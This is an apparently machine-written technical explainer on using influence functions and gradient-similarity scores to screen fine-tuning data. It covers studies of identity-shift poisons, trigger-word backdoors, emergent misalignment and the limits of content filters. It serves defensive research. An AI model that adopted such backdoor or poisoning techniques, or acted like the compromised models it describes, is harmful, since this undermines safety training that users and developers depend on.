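# Influence functions and data attribution for screening training examples before a model update

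## What it means to screen an example before the model learns from it

Data attribution methods estimate how much individual training examples contribute to a machine learning model's behavior. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang brought into modern machine learning in 2017, are the best known. Developers mostly use these methods after training, to rank training examples by their estimated contribution to a strange or harmful answer. The same estimates might also work as a screen, with a developer scoring each new example before training on it and leaving out those predicted to make the model worse.

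### Loss, gradient and update

A language model assigns a probability to each possible continuation of a text. These probabilities depend on a very large set of numbers, the weights, which training adjusts. The loss measures how badly the model does on an example. For an example made of a prompt and a desired response, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives that response. The loss is about 0.69 for a response with probability 0.5 and about 0.11 for one with probability 0.9.

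The gradient of the loss contains one number per weight: the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. Together these numbers give the direction of change that would raise the loss fastest, and a training step moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction. Fine-tuning means continuing this process on a finished model with a smaller and more specific dataset. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write it as a search for a weight change $\Delta\theta$:

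$$\underset{\Delta\theta}{\operatorname{argmin}} \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p(a_i \mid [s_i, u_i]; \theta + \Delta\theta)$$

$\theta$ stands for the weights at the start, $s_i$ for the standing instructions in example $i$, $u_i$ for the user's message and $a_i$ for the desired response. The sum has no term for preserving what the model could already do, so it adds no penalty if the easiest way to fit the new examples also makes the model less likely to refuse dangerous requests.

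An update is one round of training that changes the weights, from a single gradient step to a full fine-tuning run. Suppose a company runs an assistant, collects its conversations with users, and fine-tunes the assistant on a selection of them every week. Each conversation that the model hasn't learned from yet and that could go into the next update is a candidate example. Screening means deciding which candidates to include.

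Screening is harder for a model that keeps learning than for a single fine-tuning run. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) cites earlier work showing that the same example can have different effects at different points in training, so a score computed last month may no longer be accurate. It also covers learners that influence their own future data. The assistant's answers affect what users write next, so leaving out one conversation can change later candidate examples as well as the weights.

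### Three kinds of harmful candidate

The most obvious examples to screen for are openly harmful ones, in which a dangerous request is followed by an answer that complies. A small number of these can make a model comply with harmful requests. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned two 2023 models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, on between 10 and 100 such pairs, then tested them on 330 harmful instructions. GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 5, and the share that got the worst grade (the harmfulness rate) rose from 1.8% to 88.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo after ten examples, and from 0.3% to 50% for Llama-2 after five gradient steps.

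Other text looks harmless but still weakens safety. The same team fine-tuned both models on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with answers. One pass over Alpaca raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 5.5% to 31.8%, and one pass over Dolly raised it from 4.5% to 23.9%. The damage is smaller than with openly harmful pairs, but it is unintended. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls the examples responsible "safety-degrading data". A small part of a dataset seems to cause much of the damage. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding from *What is in Your Safe Data?* (He, Xia and Henderson, 2024) that fine-tuning on 100 selected benign examples led a model to comply with over 70% of harmful requests, compared with 13% for 100 random ones. Scoring examples one by one would have little point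 if they all did equal damage.

It is not obvious why ordinary questions and answers should have this effect. *DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared the internal activations of Llama3-8B-Instruct before and after such an update along two directions, one separating harmful from harmless prompts and the other separating compliant responses from refusals. After the update, harmful and harmless prompts remained clearly separated, but the activations on harmful prompts had moved well towards compliance. This suggests that the model still distinguishes the two kinds of prompt but has become more likely to answer both. Qi and colleagues had suggested that the model may forget its earlier safety training, which might cause a similar shift towards compliance.

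A poison is a training example that somebody plants to cause a behaviour they want. In the running case any user could do this, because users' messages are among the candidates. Since a poison is defined by intent, its content can be openly harmful or look harmless. Qi and colleagues wrote ten conversations in which the model takes on a new identity, the "Absolutely Obedient Agent", and fulfils innocent requests with a fixed phrase of agreement. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on them for ten passes raised its harmfulness rate from 0% to 87.3%. The test requests addressed the model by its new name, so part of the effect may depend on using that name.

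A backdoor creates this dependence deliberately. It is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. The same team trained a model on 100 harmful examples, each with three "magic words" added to the request, and 100 refusals of harmful requests without those words. The model had a harmfulness rate of 4.2% on plain requests and 63.3% on requests with the magic words, so a safety test without the trigger would have found little wrong with it. Souly and colleagues found in 2025 that the number of poisoned examples needed to compromise a model stays nearly constant as the dataset grows.

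Fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad data can also make it behave harmfully in many unrelated areas, an effect called emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues first described it in 2025, after fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) found that wrong advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance also causes it. When asked for quick ways to make money, a GPT-4o trained on bad car advice proposed robbing a bank. Subtly wrong advice led to slightly more misalignment than absurdly wrong advice, though the grading may explain some of the gap because it excluded absurd answers as incoherent. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) distinguishes emergent misalignment from a loss of refusals, in which the model becomes more willing to help people who ask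 for something harmful. Wang and colleagues' results support this distinction, since a version of GPT-4o without any training to refuse became misaligned to a similar degree.

### What an example contains and what it does

A content filter classifies a candidate example by its text. Most filters are classifiers with a fixed list of harm categories, such as OpenAI's Moderation API, and they need no access to the model being trained. Qi and colleagues ran three such tools on 100 of their openly harmful request-answer pairs. The OpenAI tool flagged 17% of the requests and 21% of the answers, and the other two did no better on the requests. GPT-4, given a written policy and a grading scale, flagged all 100. The low rates therefore reflect the limits of 2023 tools, and a better classifier can catch the examples they missed.

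None of the tools tested, including GPT-4, flagged the ten obedient-agent conversations. A reviewer instructed to look for attempts to change the model's identity would probably have caught them. Such instructions would not help with Alpaca, because no one knows in advance which feature of the text is dangerous.

An influence-based screen estimates how training on a candidate example would change the model's weights. It needs a target set of examples of the bad behaviour, such as harmful answers to dangerous requests. The screen gives each candidate an influence score, which estimates how much training on it would change that behaviour. The simplest version compares the gradient on the candidate with the gradient on the target set. If the two gradients point in similar directions, a training step that lowers the loss on an innocent-looking candidate also lowers the loss on the harmful answers,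 making the model more likely to give them. This can happen even when the candidate and the harmful answers share no words, so an influence-based screen could in principle catch examples that a content filter misses.

Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning models on insecure code led to broad misalignment, but not when users in the training data had requested the code for teaching purposes. A filter for vulnerable code would remove both datasets and a filter for threats and slurs would keep both, so neither would single out the dataset that caused the misalignment. Whether gradients reflect the difference between the datasets is an empirical question.

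Li et al. and Zhang et al. score candidates by representation similarity, comparing the model's internal activations on a candidate with its activations on harmful answers and on refusals. Unlike a content filter's scores, these scores depend on the model, but they do not estimate any change in its weights.

### Measuring a screen

Suppose this week's data contains ten conversations, three of them harmful, and a screen ranks all ten by score. The harmful ones rank first, third and sixth, and the company drops the top four.

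Precision is the share of dropped conversations that were harmful, here two of four, or 50%. Recall is the share of harmful conversations that the company dropped, here two of three, or 67%. Both depend on how many conversations the company drops. If it drops six, recall rises to 100% and precision stays at 50%, but three of the six are good conversations.

AUC and AUPRC summarise the ranking over all possible cuts. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful conversation ranks above a randomly chosen harmless one. Here 17 of the 21 such pairs are in the right order, which gives 0.81. A random ranking scores about 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. AUPRC is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall. A common way to compute it is to average the precision at each rank where a harmful conversation appears (1/1, 2/3 and 3/6), which gives 0.72. A random ranking would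 score roughly the harmful share of the pile, here 0.3.

Adding ninety harmless conversations that all rank below the first ten raises AUC to 0.99 but leaves AUPRC at 0.72. A company that drops the top four conversations still loses two good ones along with two bad ones. AUPRC is therefore more informative when harmful examples are rare, as they usually are. *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution* (Pan, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports AUPRC, and one of its tests hid 97 unsafe examples among 41,700 others.

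Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests or attack attempts that get a harmful response. It measures the model rather than the ranking of training examples. To test a filter, researchers train one model on all the data and another on the filtered data, then compare their ASRs. ASR depends heavily on the choice of attack and on who or what grades the answers, so comparisons across studies are risky. A filter that does better on detection measures can also do worse on ASR. In one of Pan and colleagues' tests, a content classifier ranked the unsafe examples better, but removing examples by influence score gave a safer model after retraining, as measured on only 20 prompts.

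### Before the update and after it

After-training attribution starts from a model that has already learned from the data, and usually from an answer that somebody has already seen. In a typical experiment, *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) fine-tunes a model on 4,750 clean examples and 250 harmful ones, then searches the training set for the examples behind each harmful response. It reaches an AUPRC of nearly 100%. According to *Traceprop* (2026), the methods that dominate in practice all work on a finished model and need at least one extra pass over the whole training set. *Traceprop* avoids the extra passes by keeping the gradients that training computes anyway. This saves a good deal of computation, but the scores still come too late to keep an example out of the update.

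Before-training attribution scores candidate examples the model has not yet learned from. With no updated model to inspect, it must use gradients at the current weights to estimate an effect that would build up over many steps. Often no bad behaviour has been observed yet, so someone must decide in advance what to guard against and assemble a target set for it. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) considers scoring with the model as it was before fine-tuning. It notes that this departs from the theory, because influence functions assume a model that has finished training, but argues that the scores should still be useful because the gradients show which way the loss would fall. *Concept Influence* (2026) lists running entirely on the base model as an advantage of its methods, because developers can then anticipate the effect of data without fine-tuning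 on them.

An experiment by Reddy and colleagues shows how much it can matter whether gradients are taken before or after fine-tuning. They took Betley and colleagues' 6,000 insecure-code examples and 6,000 closely matched secure ones, and scored each by how similar its gradient was to those of harmful answers from models that insecure code had misaligned. For a 24-billion-weight Mistral model, the AUC for telling the two sets apart was 0.865 with gradients taken after the insecure-code fine-tuning and 0.431, a little worse than chance, with gradients taken before it. For a Qwen coding model, the AUC was 0.604 after and 0.552 before. The harmful answers seem to have come from the misaligned models in both conditions, so even the pre-fine-tuning figures relied on material that a real screen would not have had.

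Emergent misalignment is hard to screen for because the connection between insecure code and advice to rob a bank may not exist in the weights until training creates it. The same team had more success with more direct kinds of harm. They filtered a large dataset using gradients from a small general-purpose model, and the models they trained on the remainder were harder to attack. Still, a result obtained after training is weak evidence that a screen would work until somebody repeats it on the weights from before training. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) makes the related point that examples that mattered a great deal in earlier training are not necessarily a good choice of data for the next round.

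For the assistant that learns every week, the two kinds of attribution can be used together. When the developers trace a harmful answer to last week's conversations, they can add both the answer and those conversations to the target set for the next update. Screening would still catch the first examples of a new kind of harm only if they matched a target set that someone wrote without having seen them.

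## How the effect of one training example is estimated

The direct way to find out what one example does to a model is to train twice, once with the example and once without it, and compare the two models. The difference is the leave-one-out effect:

$$\mathrm{LOO}(z,q) = L(q,\hat\theta_{-z}) - L(q,\hat\theta)$$

Here $z$ is the training example and $q$ is an example of the target behaviour, which for a safety screen means a harmful request with a harmful answer. The weights after training on all the data are $\hat\theta$, and the weights after training on all of it except $z$ are $\hat\theta_{-z}$. If the loss on $q$ is higher without $z$, then including $z$ made the harmful answer more probable.

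A company that collects 10,000 conversations a week would need 10,000 extra fine-tuning runs to measure the effect of each conversation on the model. Influence scores replace those runs with a calculation on gradients.

### Which way the sign points

Sign conventions differ between papers. From here on, a positive influence score means that training on the example makes the target behaviour more likely or, in terms of loss, lowers the loss on the target example. The leave-one-out effect above follows this convention, as does *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026). *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) instead gives the rate at which the target loss rises as the example gets more weight, so a negative score there marks an example that supports the behaviour. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts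 through Influence Functions* (2020) puts a minus sign in front of that rate, which matches the convention here.

The terms for a training example's effect can also mislead. Koh and Liang call an example helpful if it lowers the loss on a test case and harmful if it raises the loss. These terms make sense when the test case is a correct answer, but when it is a harmful answer, the "helpful" examples are the ones to drop. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) uses the more neutral terms proponent and opponent. A developer screening for safety wants to find the proponents of harmful answers.

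### The influence function

The idea comes from robust statistics, which studies how far a few unusual observations can shift an estimate. Frank Hampel described the influence curve in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation* (1974). It is essentially a first derivative, the rate at which an estimate changes when one value gets slightly more weight.

The mean is the easiest case. The numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 have a mean of 4. If the 10 gets a little extra weight, the mean moves at a rate of 10 − 4 = 6 per unit of weight. Removing the 10 amounts to giving it an extra weight of −1/5, so this derivative predicts that the mean will fall by 1.2. It actually falls by 1.5, because the other four numbers have a mean of 2.5. The error shrinks in larger datasets because each value carries less of the weight.

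Statisticians in the 1970s and 1980s used related calculations to find observations that dominated a fitted model. Cook (1986) mentions attempts to base the reweighting of single observations on Hampel's curve, but suggests that the curve may be a hindrance. The datasets in this early work were tiny, and Koh and Liang cite one study with 24 observations and 10 parameters. Koh and Liang made the calculation practical for much larger models.

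Their derivation starts from weights $\hat\theta$ that minimise the average training loss $R(\theta)$ over $n$ examples. Now give one example $z$ a small extra weight $\varepsilon$:

$$\hat\theta_\varepsilon = \underset{\theta}{\operatorname{argmin}}\; R(\theta) + \varepsilon L(z,\theta)$$

Setting $\varepsilon = 0$ changes nothing, $\varepsilon = -1/n$ removes the example from the training set, and $\varepsilon = 1/n$ adds it with the same weight as the others. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, derive the formula for adding an example and note that the approximation is symmetric, so it works equally well for removal. Adding is the relevant case for screening a candidate because it isn't in the training set yet.

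At a minimum the gradient is zero, so the new weights must satisfy

$$\nabla R(\hat\theta_\varepsilon) + \varepsilon \nabla L(z,\hat\theta_\varepsilon) = 0$$

Write $\Delta$ for the shift $\hat\theta_\varepsilon - \hat\theta$ and $g_z$ for the gradient of the loss on $z$ at the old weights. Because the shift is small, the gradient of $R$ at the new weights is about its value at the old weights plus $H\Delta$. $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which describes how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move. This gives

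$$\nabla R(\hat\theta) + H\Delta + \varepsilon g_z \approx 0$$

after dropping a term that multiplies $\varepsilon$ by $\Delta$, since both are small. The first term is zero because $\hat\theta$ was a minimum. Solving for the shift gives

$$\Delta \approx -\varepsilon H^{-1} g_z$$

The last step turns the shift in the weights into a change in behaviour. If $g_q$ is the gradient of the loss on the target example, then a small shift changes that loss by about $g_q^\top \Delta$, or $-\varepsilon\, g_q^\top H^{-1} g_z$. Reversing the sign to fit the convention gives the influence function:

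$$I(z,q) = g_q^\top H^{-1} g_z$$

Adding $z$ to the training set lowers the target loss by about $I(z,q)/n$.

The derivation assumes that the loss has second derivatives, since otherwise there is no Hessian, and that training has converged to a minimum, since otherwise $\nabla R(\hat\theta)$ may not vanish. Koh and Liang also assume that the training loss is strictly convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point) and that the Hessian is positive definite (the loss curves upwards in every direction from $\hat\theta$). Without this upward curvature, the Hessian may have no inverse, or the inverse may reverse the sign of part of the score. Large neural networks usually violate these assumptions, so Grosse and colleagues treat the score as an estimate of a different quantity, the proximal Bregman response function, which measures the example's effect while keeping the model close to where training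 left it.

A common fix is to add a small positive number $\lambda$, called damping, to every diagonal entry of the Hessian, which makes it invertible if $\lambda$ is large enough. Koh and Liang used $\lambda = 0.01$ for a small image classifier with 2,616 weights that hadn't converged. They retrained it without each of the 100 most influential images in turn, and the predicted and actual changes in loss had a correlation of 0.86. The predictions closely matched the actual changes for a simpler model that met the assumptions, a logistic regression on 55,000 images of handwritten digits. Both tests used examples that the model had already trained on.

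A real target set has many examples, and the same formula covers it. Grosse and colleagues note that $q$'s loss can be replaced by any measurable quantity that varies smoothly with the weights. For example, *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the average log-probability that a model gives to the desired responses to 300 questions it should decline to answer. Since the score is linear in the target gradient, a developer can average the gradients over the target set once and score every candidate against the average. In that paper's retraining tests, however, giving the top-scoring examples more weight or deleting them often failed to shift the behaviour in the predicted direction.

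### What the Hessian contributes

The inverse Hessian accounts for how freely the weights can move in each direction. Koh and Liang describe it as a measure of the "resistance" of the other training examples. One extra example can't move the weights far in a direction where the training loss curves steeply, because that would make the model much worse on the rest of the data. The same push moves them much further in a direction where the loss is nearly flat.

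Leaving out the Hessian correction can give the estimated effect the wrong sign. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, then scored the training images against a test image of a 7. Without the Hessian, every training 7 seemed to help the model recognise the test image and every training 1 seemed to hurt. This happened because pixel values are never negative, so the dot product of two images can't be negative. With the Hessian, many training 7s turned out to hurt. They looked so different from the test image that learning from them made the model less sure the test image was a 7.

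### One training step

The effect of a single training step is easier to estimate, because no minimum is needed. Plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta - \eta g_z$. For a small step, the target loss changes by about the target gradient times the change in the weights:

$$L(q,\theta - \eta g_z) - L(q,\theta) \approx -\eta\, g_q \cdot g_z$$

The dot product $g_q \cdot g_z$ multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. If it is positive, the step lowers the target loss, so the dot product can serve as a score with the right sign, called gradient similarity. The influence function reduces to this score if the Hessian is replaced by the identity matrix, which treats the loss as equally curved in every direction, and Sindlinger and colleagues include it in their comparison on that basis.

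Pruthi and colleagues checked the approximation on a digit classifier with 240,000 weights. At each training step they compared the predicted change in loss on 100 test images with the actual change, and the correlation was 0.978. Each step used a whole batch of examples, so the test doesn't show how well the method divides the credit among them. A step on a batch of $b$ examples uses their average gradient, so each example's credit is its own dot product times $\eta/b$. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey, points out that if credit weren't calculated separately for each example, one that made the prediction worse could share the credit for a batch that improved it.

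### Two candidates compared

Take a model with only two weights. The gradient of the loss on a harmful response is (1, 2). Candidate A has the gradient (2, −0.5) and candidate B has (0.1, 1). The dot products are

- for A, 1 × 2 + 2 × (−0.5) = 1
- for B, 1 × 0.1 + 2 × 1 = 2.1

Both gradient similarities are positive, so both candidates look harmful by this measure. With a learning rate of 0.01, one step on A would lower the loss on the harmful response by about 0.01, and one step on B by about 0.021. Since the loss is a negative logarithm, the step on B would make the response about 2% more probable.

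Now suppose the Hessian has 4 and 0.5 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so that the training loss is eight times as curved along the first weight as along the second. Its inverse has 0.25 and 2 on the diagonal. The influence function gives

- for A, 1 × 0.25 × 2 + 2 × 2 × (−0.5) = −1.5
- for B, 1 × 0.25 × 0.1 + 2 × 2 × 1 = 4.025

B looks even more harmful than before, but A now appears to make the harmful response less likely. Training on A pushes the first weight in the direction that makes the harmful response more likely and the second in the direction that makes it less likely. The rest of the data keeps the first weight from moving much, so the effect on the second weight determines the result.

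The two scores for A describe different amounts of training. Suppose the company adds A to the existing dataset with a small extra weight and continues training on all of it, with a learning rate of 0.01. If the loss on the existing data is exactly quadratic with this Hessian and A's gradient stays constant, we can calculate the weights at every step. The loss on the harmful response falls for the first 20 steps, returns to its starting value after about 48, and stays above it from then on. The first weight moves quickly and soon stops, while the second moves slowly but ends up moving further. Gradient similarity would be right about A for an update of 20 steps, and the influence function would be right for an update of several hundred.

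Damping, which adds $\lambda$ to the diagonal, can also change the sign of A's score. The score becomes $2/(4+\lambda) - 1/(0.5+\lambda)$, which is negative for $\lambda$ below 3 and positive above it. As $\lambda$ grows, the two directions are weighted more equally, and the ranking approaches the one from gradient similarity. A developer who picks a large $\lambda$ for numerical stability may therefore remove most of the curvature correction without intending to.

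### Adding up the steps of a training run

An update usually has many steps, and the gradients change along the way. *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) distinguishes static estimators, which use only the final weights, from dynamic ones, which follow the weights through training. The influence function is a static estimator, and the best-known dynamic estimator is TracIn, by Pruthi and colleagues.

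In its ideal form, TracIn records the loss on the target before and after every step that uses example $z$ and adds up the reductions. If each step uses one example, the scores of all the examples add up exactly to the total fall in the target loss over the run. This would require knowing the target in advance and measuring its loss at every step. In practice, developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training, and TracIn adds up the dot products at those:

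$$\mathrm{TracInCP}(z,q) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \eta_i\, \nabla L(z,\theta_i) \cdot \nabla L(q,\theta_i)$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the $i$-th of $k$ checkpoints and $\eta_i$ is the learning rate used around that time. The formula assumes that training visited each example once between checkpoints. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, notes that relying on a few checkpoints may make the estimate less accurate. The choice of checkpoints also matters. In Pruthi and colleagues' digit experiment, scores from a single checkpoint in the middle of training agreed better with the step-by-step scores than scores from the last checkpoint did, because by the end the loss had flattened and the gradients were small.

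TracIn also did well at finding errors in training data. Pruthi and colleagues gave 10% of a set of 50,000 small photographs a wrong label, trained a classifier on them, and ranked the images by how much training on each one reduced the loss on that same image. More than 80% of the wrong labels were in the top fifth of TracIn's ranking, compared with less than 50% for the influence function. They computed both scores on only the last layer of the network, because inverting the Hessian for the whole model would have taken too much computation, so the comparison doesn't show which method is better in general. The test also ranked images after the model had trained on them, and a wrong label is a simpler kind of fault than a harmful conversation.

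TracIn and the leave-one-out effect also treat duplicates differently. If a training set contains fifty near-copies of a poisoned example, removing one changes almost nothing, because the model learns the same thing from the other forty-nine. Pruthi and colleagues see this as a weakness of any definition based on removal, and TracIn credits each copy whenever training uses it. The problem is smaller before the update, because the model hasn't learned from any of the copies yet, so each still has a large gradient and can get a high score by either method.

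The TracIn paper also treats the formula as valid for examples the model has never trained on, because the score can be read as the effect an example would have had if training had visited it at each checkpoint. The company with the weekly assistant could therefore score a new conversation at the checkpoints it saved last week. The score would describe what the conversation would have done to last week's model, and the company would have to assume that this week's model would respond similarly.

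### Comparing directions only

*LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) adapts TracIn to choose fine-tuning data for language models before the main training run. It aims to select the 5% of a pool of about 270,000 examples that would most improve a particular skill, such as reasoning, judged against a few sample questions. A safety screen can instead use the same score with a set of harmful answers as the target and remove the highest-scoring candidates.

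Xia and colleagues changed the score in two ways. The first was to account for the optimiser. Developers usually train language models with Adam, which sets each weight's step by dividing a running average of its recent gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares. The score therefore replaces the candidate's gradient with the step that Adam would take, written $\Gamma(z,\theta)$. On Adam's first step, when there are no earlier gradients to average, the division leaves little more than the sign of each number, so candidate A's gradient of (2, −0.5) becomes (1, −1). Its dot product with the harmful response's gradient is then −1 instead of 1. B's gradient becomes (1, 1), which gives 3. On that first step, training on A would therefore make the harmful response less likely with Adam, but more likely with plain gradient descent.

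The second change deals with length. The loss on an example is usually an average over the tokens (words or pieces of words) in its response, and so is its gradient. Averaging over many tokens tends to give a smaller gradient, so dot products favour short responses. Xia and colleagues found that this made the selected data markedly worse. Their remedy is the cosine, which divides the dot product by the lengths of both vectors and so compares only their directions. It runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. The complete rule is

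$$\mathrm{Inf}(z,q) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \bar\eta_i \cos\big(\nabla L(q,\theta_i),\, \Gamma(z,\theta_i)\big)$$

where $\theta_i$ is the checkpoint after the $i$-th pass over the data and $\bar\eta_i$ is the average learning rate in that pass.

The cosines of the plain gradients are 0.22 for candidate A and 0.93 for candidate B. A's cosine is less than a quarter of B's, whereas its dot product was about half of B's. Dividing by length cannot change the sign, so A still appears mildly harmful.

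The cosine no longer estimates how much the loss will change. If the model already predicts a response almost perfectly, its gradient is close to zero and training on it will do very little, but the cosine can still be high if the gradient's direction matches the target. Hammoudeh and Lowd argue that the opposite error is worse when looking for planted data. Gradient-based scores tend to rank well-learned examples as unimportant, even when a group of them caused the behaviour. In one test, they planted 150 images of handwritten zeros among 10,000 photographs of frogs and aeroplanes. The standard scores failed to trace the model's predictions on new zeros back to the planted ones, and normalising the scores raised AUPRC by up to 25 times. But the model had already learned the planted images in that test. A candidate that the model hasn't seen is less likely to have such a small gradient, so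 this argument for the cosine is weaker before an update than the argument from length.

When the target set covers several skills, Xia and colleagues average the gradients within each skill and give each candidate its highest score on any skill. This would suit a safety screen too, because averaging over fraud, weapons and self-harm together could hide a conversation that strongly promotes only one of them.

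### What a developer can compute before the update

All of these scores need the gradients of the target set and the candidate, which a developer can compute at the current weights. They differ in what else they need.

| Quantity | Used by | Available before the update? |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients at the current weights | all of the scores | yes |
| Hessian at the current weights | influence function | yes, though only approximately in a large model |
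| Checkpoints from earlier training | TracIn | yes, if the developer saved them |
| Checkpoints from the coming update | TracIn and LESS | no |
| Adam's running averages during the update | LESS | no |
| The minimum the update will reach | influence function | no |

Xia and colleagues describe the missing checkpoints as a circular problem, because the weights after the first pass depend on the training examples, which the scores are meant to select. They avoid it with a short warm-up run, training a model on a random 5% of the pool for four passes and using its checkpoints and Adam averages to score everything else. Leaving out the warm-up gave worse results. With it, training on the selected 5% often gave a better model than training on the whole pool, which is good evidence that scores computed before the main run can be useful. But missing many good examples is acceptable when choosing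 data to improve a skill, while a safety screen may fail if it misses a few bad ones.

Warming up a model for screening also means training a copy of it on conversations that nobody has checked. This does little direct harm if the copy never serves users, and it might even improve the scores. Gradients from Reddy and colleagues' Mistral model could be used to identify insecure code only after the model had trained on it. But that training set held thousands of insecure examples, and a random sample of ordinary conversations would contain far fewer bad ones.

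The influence function assumes the weights are at a minimum, and there is no equally simple substitute when they aren't. The usual approach is to apply the formula at the current weights, and Koh and Liang give some justification for this. If the weights are close to a minimum, the shift that follows from adding an example has two parts, the influence function's estimate and a change that comes from the training that remains. The second part is the same for every example, so it doesn't affect how they rank, and the ranking can still be right even though the predicted change in the weights is off.

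This justification is weaker for fine-tuning on new data, because the current weights may be far from the minimum of the new loss. It is also unclear which Hessian to use. The derivation assumes that the loss still includes all the earlier training data and so penalizes changes that make the model worse on it. In a fine-tuning run that uses only this week's conversations, the loss instead penalizes changes that make the model worse on the other conversations in the update. A developer could compute a Hessian from those conversations, but which ones to include depends on which ones pass the screen.

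## Why the estimates go wrong in deep networks

Influence functions assume that the training loss is bowl-shaped and that training has fully converged, but deep networks usually don't meet these conditions. To see how much this matters, researchers remove training examples one at a time, retrain, and compare the actual change in loss on a test case with the predicted change. These tests use examples the model has already trained on, which are easier to score than candidates for a future update.

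### Scores compared with retraining

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, ran this comparison on networks of increasing size. They began with a network small enough to compute the Hessian exactly and trained it on Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers. They took the test flower with the highest loss and retrained the network without each of that flower's most influential training examples in turn, starting from the trained weights. They measured agreement with the Spearman correlation, which depends only on how the predicted and actual changes rank the examples. It is 1 if the two rankings match and about 0 if they are unrelated.

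Training with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, gave a correlation of 0.97, compared with 0.51 without it. Widening the network's hidden layer from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered it. The loss curved more sharply in deeper networks, which may make the influence function's straight-line approximation less accurate.

They then moved to image classifiers trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). For each network they picked two test images, one with the highest loss and one with the median loss, and retrained without each of the 40 training images with the highest scores. These are the Spearman correlations for networks trained with weight decay:

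| Network | MNIST, highest-loss image | MNIST, median image | CIFAR-10, highest-loss image | CIFAR-10, median image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network (2,600 weights) | 0.87 | 0.82 | not tested | not tested |
| LeNet (44,000 weights on MNIST) | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

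The small network is similar to the one for which Koh and Liang reported a good match, and the match is much worse in the larger networks. The small network's correlation was much lower without weight decay, only 0.35 on the highest-loss digit. But VGG13 and ResNet-18 had higher correlations without weight decay on the highest-loss CIFAR-10 image, so no simple rule about weight decay holds for every network.

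For the small network, correlations also varied with the test case, from 0.38 to 0.92 depending on which high-loss digit the team tested. The scores were accurate for the most influential training images but much less so for images around the 30th percentile. A screen that drops the highest-scoring candidates therefore relies on the more accurate end of the ranking. Harmful candidates with middling scores are more of a problem because their exact rank is unreliable.

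On ImageNet, with 1.2 million training images, the correlations for a ResNet-50 were below 0.15 for both test images. But retraining may not have been a reliable check on the estimates. When Basu and colleagues trained the model for two more passes without removing any images, the loss on one test image fell by 0.679 and the loss on the other rose by 0.066. Changes of that size can easily hide the effect of removing one image in 1.2 million.

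Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) argued in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* that the validation procedure might be causing the apparent fragility. They repeated the Iris experiment 50 times from different random starting weights and found no statistically significant effect of depth or width on the correlation. Unlike in the original experiment, they computed the scores and retrained on the last layer only, which could make depth matter less.

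They had two objections to the procedure. The first is that the Spearman correlation ignores the size of the changes. They show two cases that both score about 0.85. In one, the predicted and actual changes match apart from their scale, and in the other they differ greatly. This matters less for a screen, which needs to rank the candidates, than for a developer who wants to know how much harm one candidate would do. The second objection is to retraining from the trained weights. On MNIST the test loss fluctuated during retraining, which suggests that the model left the minimum it had settled in, and the influence function only describes small changes around that minimum.

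Epifano and colleagues still found that the correlation fell sharply in larger networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Both teams agree that the scores match retraining poorly in the larger image classifiers, but they disagree about whether the scores or the retraining are at fault. Epifano and colleagues say they could not establish exactly where the procedure fails.

### What the influence function approximates instead

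Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, split the difference between the scores and retraining into five parts:

- Warm-start gap: the influence function describes changes near the trained weights, while a model retrained from scratch may end up in a different minimum.
- Proximity gap: damping acts as a penalty on moving away from the trained weights, and ordinary retraining has no such penalty.
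- Non-convergence gap: developers usually stop training before it reaches a minimum, so more training changes the model even if no example is missing.
- Linearization error: the formula replaces a curved response with a straight line.
- Solver error: the inverse Hessian of a large model is only approximate.

They measured all five in small fully connected networks, image classifiers, an autoencoder and a two-layer language model. The three gaps accounted for most of the difference, and in most networks the linearization and solver errors were at least ten times smaller. They conclude that the influence function is a fairly accurate estimate of something other than the effect of retraining.

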